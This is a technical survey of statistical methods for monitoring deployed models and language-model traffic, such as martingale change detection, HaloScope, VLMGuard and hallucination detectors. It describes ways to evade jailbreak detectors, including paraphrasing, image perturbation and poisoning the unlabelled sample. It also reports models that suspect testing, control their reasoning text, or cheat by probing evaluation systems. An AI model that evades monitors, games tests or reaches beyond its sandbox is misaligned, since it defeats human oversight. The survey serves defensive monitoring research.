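They tested their method on ImageNet photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the score. After 8,000 clean images, they corrupted every image, for example with noise or blur. With 1,000 reference images, the method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for an earlier method without restarts. Such short delays are possible because all the images changed at once.

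Another option is to give every new bettor a full unit of wealth. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the wealth of all the bettors, and the CUSUM procedure takes the largest. Since new money keeps coming in, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm no longer holds. Instead, with an alarm threshold of γ, the average time until the first false alarm, called the average run length, is guaranteed to be at least γ items.

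Bhattacharyya and Ramdas note that a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, while a detector whose chance of ever raising one is below 100% has an infinite average run length. A detector can also have a long average run length despite frequent early false alarms, if a few runs last extremely long. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's restarting procedures prevent this by keeping the chance of a false alarm in the first m items to at most m/γ.

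The detection delay of the restarting procedures is about ln γ divided by the KL divergence, however long the stream ran without novelties. A chatbot operator who accepts one false alarm a month could set γ to 30 million and would detect the novelties in the example after about 45,000 requests. That false alarm rate may be acceptable if a team of reviewers handles the alarms. If an alarm shuts the chatbot down, the stricter guarantee is worth the extra delay.

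### A limited trusted sample

The operator can compute p-values against a growing or a fixed reference sample. If the operator adds each request to the sample after the bettor has bet on it, the p-values in a nominal stream are independent. But once novelties appear, they are also added to the sample and make later novelties look ordinary. A fixed sample avoids this contamination, but its sampling errors affect every bet.

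Suppose the operator in the example has 9,999 trusted items, and the bet wins on requests that score higher than the tenth-highest of them. On average over trusted samples, 0.1% of nominal requests score that high, but for any one sample the share can easily be a third higher or lower. If it is above 0.144%, the wealth grows even without novelties, and a false alarm is certain. The share is that high for about 9% of trusted samples of this size, but for fewer than one in 1,000 samples of 99,999 items. Drift in nominal traffic that raises the share above 0.144% also causes a false alarm, which no trusted sample collected before the drift can prevent.

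Liu, Prinster and Orabona guard against sampling error with a penalty from earlier work by Shaer and colleagues. For a stake η between −1 and 1, the wealth changes by a factor of

1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε),

where ε is a limit on the error of the p-values and κ is a scaling constant. The penalty makes the bets fair or unfavourable in a nominal stream whenever the limit ε holds, which it does for, say, 95% of reference samples. But the bet depends on the average p-value, and novelties at 0.1% of traffic shift this average by at most 0.0005. With the standard formula for ε, the penalty is larger than this shift unless the reference sample has more than seven million items. The method therefore suits changes that affect much of the traffic.

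*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the penalty by working out how the p-values from a fixed sample depend on one another. With n reference items, if c of the first t − 1 requests scored between two neighbouring reference scores, the next nominal request falls into the same gap with probability (c + 1)/(n + t). A bettor can bet against these exact probabilities. But the probability for a gap also rises as novelties fall into it, so a small reference sample still limits how much evidence can build up.

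### Lower alarm thresholds

The threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly where the slack comes from. For a nominal stream and a threshold b, they prove that

1 = b × P(alarm by time N) + V + D + R.

V is the average amount by which the wealth overshoots the threshold, counting zero if there is no alarm. D is the expected loss from unfavourable bets before an alarm, and R is the average wealth at time N, counting only streams with no alarm. Dropping V, D and R gives Ville's inequality.

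In the example, D is zero because the bets are fair, and R shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the overshoot remains. The true chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 20 is therefore only about 4%. A threshold of about 16 would bring it to 5% and save roughly 600 requests. de la Peña and colleagues also show that the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most R/b higher than the chance of raising one by time N. A calculation up to a finite N can therefore justify a lower threshold for an endless stream, although an operator who estimates the terms by simulation must allow for simulation error.

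Ding and colleagues find the threshold by running the same bets on many nominal reference streams of a fixed length. With 99 reference streams and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest of their peak wealths. If the real stream is nominal and exchangeable with the reference streams, its peak wealth has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this threshold. The guarantee ends when the real stream becomes longer than the reference streams.

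Neither refinement shortens the delay much, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Even halving the threshold would save only about 1,800 requests in the example. A better score helps much more. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the only scores that lose no information are those equivalent to the likelihood ratio between the new and the old data. A classifier trained on past logs cannot estimate this ratio for novelties that have only just appeared.

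### What an alarm shows

An alarm is evidence that the stream no longer matches the trusted sample. It does not identify the novel items, but reviewers can start with the items on which the test won its bets. In the example, about 16 high-scoring requests lead to the alarm, and about half of them are novel. If the score only places novelties in the top 1%, reviewers have to search about 690 high-scoring requests for 62 novel ones. They may find only drift. After they deal with the cause, the operator has to start a new test, with a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

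An alarm also doesn't show that the change is harmful. A wave of harmless homework requests can set it off, while a model may start to give worse answers to requests that look the same as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes measures such as accuracy as extremely hard and often impossible to estimate without labels. A monitor that reacts only to harmful changes therefore needs either some labels or an assumption that connects the unlabelled data to harm.

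#### WATCH

*WATCH* monitors a model that makes predictions, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, using two martingales run side by side. The first uses only the inputs. The second scores each item by how far the prediction is from the true outcome, so it needs a label for every item. When the first martingale detects a change in the inputs, the system starts reweighting the calibration sample to match them. If the second martingale still raises an alarm, the change was too extreme to correct. If the second raises an alarm when the first has detected nothing, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

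The researchers tested WATCH and a standard martingale on CIFAR-10 images, some of which they had brightened. When they slightly brightened fewer than half of the images, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH also raised no alarm when they moderately brightened 60% of the images, but it did when they severely brightened 70%. On three tabular data sets where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 items to raise an alarm, while an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly took 537 to 803. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

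The proof requires correct weights. It also requires that the order of the earlier items not affect each new item, though their values may. The researchers added this second condition after finding an error in the original theorem.

WATCH is less suitable for finding rare novelties. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Always choosing ε = −1 would lose wealth on average unless more than about 10% of items were novel. WATCH is more sensitive than this because it moves wealth between the three choices, but none of them specifically targets the very smallest p-values.

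#### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to ignore harmless changes. Their method, D3M, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over outputs, so that it can generate many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Draw a small batch of held-out nominal items, generate alternative predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions. Repeat this for many batches.
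3. Compute the same number for a batch of new items, and raise an alarm if it is among the highest fraction α of the recorded values.

The idea is that models that fit the old data equally well will disagree on new data where the classifier is unreliable. The table gives the percentage of harmful changes detected at a target false alarm rate of 10%. The Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during deployment. The last column is for a test that uses a classifier to separate old from new data.

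| Data | D3M, 10 items | D3M, 20 items | D3M, 50 items | Detectron, 50 items | Classifier test, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38 | 25 | 69 | 82 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 images | 40 | 45 | 74 | 83 | 4 |
| Tissue slides | 89 | 93 | 99 | 96 | 59 |

D3M's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart disease records. The strongest evidence that it ignores harmless changes comes from hospital data. A model trained on records from before 2018 predicted deaths about as well in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the change.

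The theory offers little support for the link between disagreement and harm. It assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so it does not cover a change in what counts as a good answer. Under one lemma, disagreement implies lower accuracy if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is a small error rate. But the disagreement rate cannot rise by more than κ, so this condition cannot hold when κ is positive.

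D3M also tests each batch separately at a fixed level. At α = 10%, an operator can expect false alarms in about one in ten nominal batches.

#### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Adding a few labels removes the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one labelled and 15 unlabelled items at each time step. A second model predicts the missing labels. The estimate of the monitored model's average loss is

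η × (loss on unlabelled items, predicted labels) + (loss on labelled items, true labels) − η × (loss on labelled items, predicted labels).

The last two terms correct for the second model's mistakes, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor that model is. The constant η sets the weight given to the predicted labels. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original loss plus a tolerance. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, like the bound from Ville's inequality.

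In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its average loss exceeded the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500 using labelled and unlabelled data, compared with step 530 using labelled data alone. With a better second model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the loss exceeded the limit at step 600. The alarms came at about step 760 with both kinds of data and 800 with labelled data alone, while a method without labels raised none. The total risk of a false alarm was set at 25%, which is high for a monitor.

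The average covers everything since deployment, so a long period of low loss delays the alarm. If the loss rises by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is five, the average stays within its limit until the period of higher loss is a third as long as the period before it. Rare novelties may never trigger an alarm. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, they raise the average loss by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the model fails on every one.

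## Monitoring language models with unlabelled traffic

Most experiments described so far used images, tables or simulated scores. A language model reads and writes text, so its operator must first turn each item into numbers and decide which text to trust.

A detector for text usually works on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. An operator who runs the language model can use its internal activations, which the model computes anyway. These activations differ between model versions, so the operator has to keep the trusted texts and run them through the new model after each update.

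### Nominal and novel text

What counts as nominal depends on the items that the operator monitors.

| Items | Nominal | Possible source of trusted data | Possible novelties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Ordinary use of the service | Recent requests that reviewers have read | A new subject or a new form of misuse |
| Answers | Correct and permitted answers | Answers that someone has checked | A new kind of error |
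| Agents' action logs | Steps that serve the assigned task | Closely supervised runs | A new way around a restriction |

Not every novel item is harmful, and something as familiar as a jailbreak copied from an old forum post can still be harmful.

Factual errors, known as hallucinations, are also harmful without being novel. Language models have always made them, so a random sample of past answers contains many. To treat hallucinations as the novel part of the mixture, the operator would need a trusted sample of correct answers, and checking answers takes a lot of work. The methods below avoid this work by making a strong assumption about embeddings and using a few labels.

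### HaloScope

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, treat the answers of a deployed model as a mixture of truthful and hallucinated ones, with π as the hallucinated share. Their method works as follows:

1. Run each question and answer through the language model, and record the activations of one layer at the last token (a word or part of a word).
2. Subtract the average over all the answers, which leaves a vector f for each one.
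3. Find the top k singular vectors v_1, …, v_k, the directions along which the answers vary most, and their singular values σ_1, …, σ_k.
4. Give each answer the score (σ_1⟨f, v_1⟩² + … + σ_k⟨f, v_k⟩²)/k, where ⟨f, v_j⟩ is the length of f along direction v_j.
5. Provisionally label answers above a threshold T as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
6. Train a small neural network on these labels, and use it to score new answers.

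SAL also filters with a singular vector, but it measures differences from the average of a trusted sample. HaloScope has no trusted sample, so it has to assume that hallucinated answers lie farther from the centre in the directions where answers vary most. This does not follow from the mixture model, and in a chatbot's logs the directions of greatest variation could just as well reflect the subject or language of a request.

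The researchers simulated traffic by having language models answer questions from four public collections. They counted an answer as truthful if an automatic measure of its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.5. The table gives the AUC for LLaMA-2-7b. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer.

| Questions | HaloScope | Best of the other methods | Perplexity |
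|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.721 |
| CoQA | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.695 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.940 | 0.804 | 0.785 |

HaloScope led by a wide margin on two collections and by less than two points on the others. On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained with the true label of every answer scored 0.810, only slightly higher than HaloScope.

HaloScope does, however, use a validation set of 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. TruthfulQA supplied only 512 unlabelled answers, about five for every labelled one. HaloScope also compared three places within a layer to read the activations from, and its main results use the best one for each family of models. For OPT-6.7b on TruthfulQA, this choice raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.732.

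These labels are used to select the layer and directions in which hallucinated answers stand out, so they partly determine what the method detects. An operator searching for an unknown kind of error would have no such labels.

The results are also somewhat unstable. Using a random 500 of the 512 unlabelled answers lowered the AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.786 to 0.755, so small differences between methods on this collection are weak evidence that one method is better.

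### VLMGuard

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same procedure to detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and requests for restricted advice, among requests that combine a picture with text. The detector can use activations from the model that will answer or, if that model is closed, from a separate open model that screens its requests.

The researchers built three unlabelled samples from public benchmarks, with malicious prompts making up about 0.5% of each. The table compares the resulting detectors, which used the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with GPT-5.4. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rate each prompt from 0 to 1. They added this comparison in a later version of the paper, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

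| Benchmarks | Malicious prompts in the unlabelled sample | AUC, VLMGuard | AUC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V | 80 of 16,103 | 0.981 | 0.942 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 4 of 981 | 0.944 | 0.864 |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 6 of 1,281 | 0.920 | 0.876 |

Like HaloScope, the method uses 100 labelled examples to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold for provisional labels. Those examples could easily have included more malicious prompts than the four or six in the smaller unlabelled samples.

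On the third pair of benchmarks, the filter flagged 20 prompts as malicious, but only five were. The classifier trained with those 20 as its malicious examples still reached an AUC of 0.920. Even when the unlabelled sample contained a single malicious prompt, the AUC was 0.882. A classifier can hardly learn what malicious prompts look like from one example, so those in these benchmarks probably already stood out in the layer and directions selected using the labels.

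The theory also offers little support when malicious prompts are rare. Fang and colleagues prove that the top direction roughly lines up with the difference between the average malicious and average benign prompt if

π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2s²,

where Δ is the distance between the two averages and s is the largest standard deviation within the classes along any direction. At π = 0.5%, Δ has to be at least 20 times s. At the chatbot's 0.01%, it has to be 141 times s. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and using several directions can help, but the malicious prompts still have to influence those directions.

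More benign traffic made detection worse in the experiments. When the unlabelled sample contained six malicious prompts, increasing the number of benign prompts from 100 to 1,275 lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.920. At the chatbot's share of novel requests, six novel requests would come with about 60,000 nominal ones. Fang and colleagues suggest periodically filtering out benign prompts, but the filter would have to identify them without discarding the malicious ones.

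On the second pair of benchmarks, VLMGuard caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 33.3% at 0.1%. At the lower rate, the chatbot's monitor would raise about 33 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. The number of false alarms is uncertain because the test had only 558 benign prompts. A single false alarm among them gives a false positive rate of 0.18%, so the test cannot measure a rate of 0.1%. If none of the 558 raised an alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.5%.

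Another test shows that VLMGuard detects a known kind of harm more than it detects novelty. The researchers took harmless exam-style questions with pictures from a different benchmark, and added 200 to the unlabelled sample and another 200 to the test. These questions differed from the original benign prompts even more than the malicious prompts did, but the classifier still gave them low scores. This is useful for operators who want to ignore harmless novelties. But because the unlabelled sample already contained questions of this type, the test does not show how the classifier would score a harmless type absent from that sample.

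### Adding a few labelled answers

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use labels openly. They start with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other collections, and also have a validation set of 100. Their method learns a single vector that the operator adds to the activations when checking an answer:

1. Train the vector on the labelled answers so that, in the last layer, truthful and hallucinated answers form two separate clusters.
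2. Assign provisional labels to the unlabelled answers according to which cluster they are closer to, while making the overall shares of the two labels match those in the labelled set.
3. Add the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training set, and train again.

The operator removes the vector when the model writes its next answer, so the method does not change what users see.

The table shows how much the unlabelled answers contributed for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last column shows the results when the method had the true label of every answer.

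| Questions | Labelled set only | With unlabelled answers | All answers labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Unlabelled answers raised the AUC by three to five points, which is at least half the possible gain in every case. But most of the performance came from the few dozen labels. About 95% of the provisional labels the method kept were correct for TruthfulQA, and 89% for TriviaQA.

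Step 2 is a problem when the target is rare. It estimates π from the shares in the labelled set, which assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample. With 32 answers, half of them hallucinated, that estimate has a standard error of nine percentage points. At the chatbot's π of 0.01%, a random sample of 32 requests would contain no novel ones 99.7% of the time, and the method could not start without them. The operator could add known examples of misuse by hand, but the shares would then be wrong and the detector would learn to find more misuse of the same kind.

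### How the early results have held up

Later tests of HaloScope on newer models have given mixed results. The table shows the AUC on TruthfulQA. The last column is for classifiers trained on labelled answers.

| Test | Model | HaloScope | Perplexity | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7b | 0.786 | 0.568 | 0.810 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.782 |
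| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.813 | 0.651 | 0.817 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Qwen3-8B | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.857 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Qwen3-14B | 0.561 | 0.689 | 0.751 |

The last two rows come from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets. Two of its authors also worked on HaloScope. For Qwen3-8B, HaloScope averaged 0.585 across all the data sets, perplexity 0.648 and the classifier trained on labels 0.757.

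The two versions of HaloScope differ, so these low figures do not refute the original results. The original reads the last token in a layer chosen on validation data, and middle layers worked best. The version in *OpenHalDet* averages over all the answer's tokens and uses the last layer by default. It also chooses its settings using labels for the whole training set, which should have helped it. The comparison still shows that the method depends heavily on details that an operator without labels could not tune. For the two Llama models in *OpenHalDet*, many of HaloScope's figures are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake, so the table leaves them out.

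A detector's measured performance also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that labels based on word overlap with a reference answer systematically overstate the performance of hallucination detectors, and that answer length can work as well as some complex methods. Du and colleagues mainly used a learned measure of similarity to label answers, but repeated the test with an overlap measure. HaloScope's AUC on TruthfulQA fell only from 0.786 to 0.742. EigenScore, which compares several answers to the same question, rose from 0.519 to 0.673, so the ranking of the methods other than HaloScope depended on the labels.

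Other researchers have moved away from relying on unlabelled traffic. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for needing unlabelled data from the same distribution as the test data, and instead uses a language model to generate more varied examples of hallucination. Du and colleagues also list large shifts between the unlabelled data and the test data as a limitation, although directions learned on TriviaQA gave an AUC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) reports that two older methods that use no labels mostly did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true.

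Lee and colleagues' experiment on malicious prompts and Ren and colleagues' experiment on AI-written text are closer to a monitor's situation, because both used a real trusted sample. But novel items made up at least a fifth of the data they tested.

### Tests and real use

A developer may want to take trusted answers from tests before release, where staff can check everything. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes such audits from monitoring during use. Models can behave differently in the two settings. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

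A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce a trusted sample with very little misbehaviour, so misbehaviour in real use would stand out. But the test questions and the model's remarks about being tested would also differ from real traffic, and a classifier would detect those differences first. To remove most of the difference in the questions, the operator can have the model answer a sample of real requests again and use the checked answers as the trusted sample.

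The text that a monitor reads may also become less informative. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and changing their thresholds cannot recover evidence that the model does not write down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without such reasoning, and better at controlling what the reasoning contains.

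#### Users who adapt

HaloScope and VLMGuard assume that unlabelled items are independent draws from a fixed mixture. This assumption no longer holds once people reword their requests to evade the monitor. Fang and colleagues tested three attacks on a detector without retraining it.

The first attack used the five lowest-scoring of 20 paraphrases of each malicious prompt. These still averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average does not show how many fell below the alarm threshold. In the second, an attacker who knew the detector's internals made small changes to the picture, which reduced the AUC from 0.920 to 0.824. The third attack moved the malicious text into the picture, and the AUC rose to 0.957. Every attack of this kind used the same sentence and a plain white picture, while the benign prompts were unchanged, so the format alone may have been enough to identify the attacks.

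None of these attacks tampered with the unlabelled sample. Since users write the chatbot's logs, an attacker could send many harmless but extreme requests. These could determine the directions of greatest variation, so the filter would select them instead of the attacker's real requests.

#### Conversations

Turns in the same conversation resemble one another. Suppose a calibration sample has 10,000 turns from 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, and alarms within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The sample measures the false positive rate only about as precisely as 1,800 independent turns would. A single odd but harmless conversation can also raise ten alarms.

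The operator can instead treat the whole conversation as one item and use its highest turn score. If the operator sets the threshold from the highest scores of complete calibration conversations, a live monitor can raise an alarm as soon as any turn exceeds it. The probability that a nominal conversation ever raises an alarm is then at most the chosen level, provided that new conversations, including their lengths, are exchangeable with the calibration ones. Conversations by the same user may still be dependent.

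#### Privacy

Fang and colleagues used only public benchmarks. For real deployments, they assume that users consent to the collection of their prompts, and they recommend limiting how long logs are kept and which analysts can read them. Each of these safeguards reduces the data available to a detector.

If the chatbot's operator deletes logs after 30 days, the unlabelled sample cannot exceed 30 million requests, about 3,000 of them novel. That is well short of the 220 million items in the rough calculation for a threshold that limits missed novelties. If users must consent to logging, people who plan to misuse the chatbot have a reason to refuse, and their refusals would make novelties rarer in the logs than in live traffic. Restricting access to the logs limits how many requests reviewers can check, and therefore the size of the trusted sample.

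### What developers do and what researchers propose

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, citing Anthropic, reports that developers use AI models to screen training environments and monitor training runs, but that people review only part of what these models flag. Partial review is enough to estimate the share of false alarms if reviewers choose alarms at random. For example, if 7.4% of 1,080 alarms are correct, a random sample of 200 gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of about two percentage points, but leaves most of the correct alarms unread.

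UK AISI used a monitor to look for cheating by models in its own tests, and revised it several times to reduce false positives. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The hand-found examples are labelled data, and testing on them can reveal only missed cheating of kinds that people recognise.

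In one of these tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it set off a security alert. Cheating was a known problem, but this route was unusual, and the alert came from a security system that was not specific to cheating.

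In OpenAI's account of its model for long tasks, staff similarly noticed new failures during limited use and then built tests for them. In both cases, the organisation relied on people and general security tools, and labels came after the discovery.

Other ideas are still proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators check how much of a developer's important agent traffic its monitors cover, including calls between agents and activity that involves model weights. Coverage limits how many novelties a monitor can catch, however good its detector is. If a monitor covers only 70% of the traffic and novelties are equally common in the rest, it can catch at most 70% of them.

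The HaloScope and VLMGuard papers suggest that chat providers could build these methods into their services. Fang and colleagues advise using the score to alert human reviewers instead of silently blocking requests, and tuning the threshold for few false positives. However, their main results are AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold. By contrast, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) frames hallucination detection as a hypothesis test. An operator could also calibrate VLMGuard's score on held-out benign prompts to control its false positive rate.
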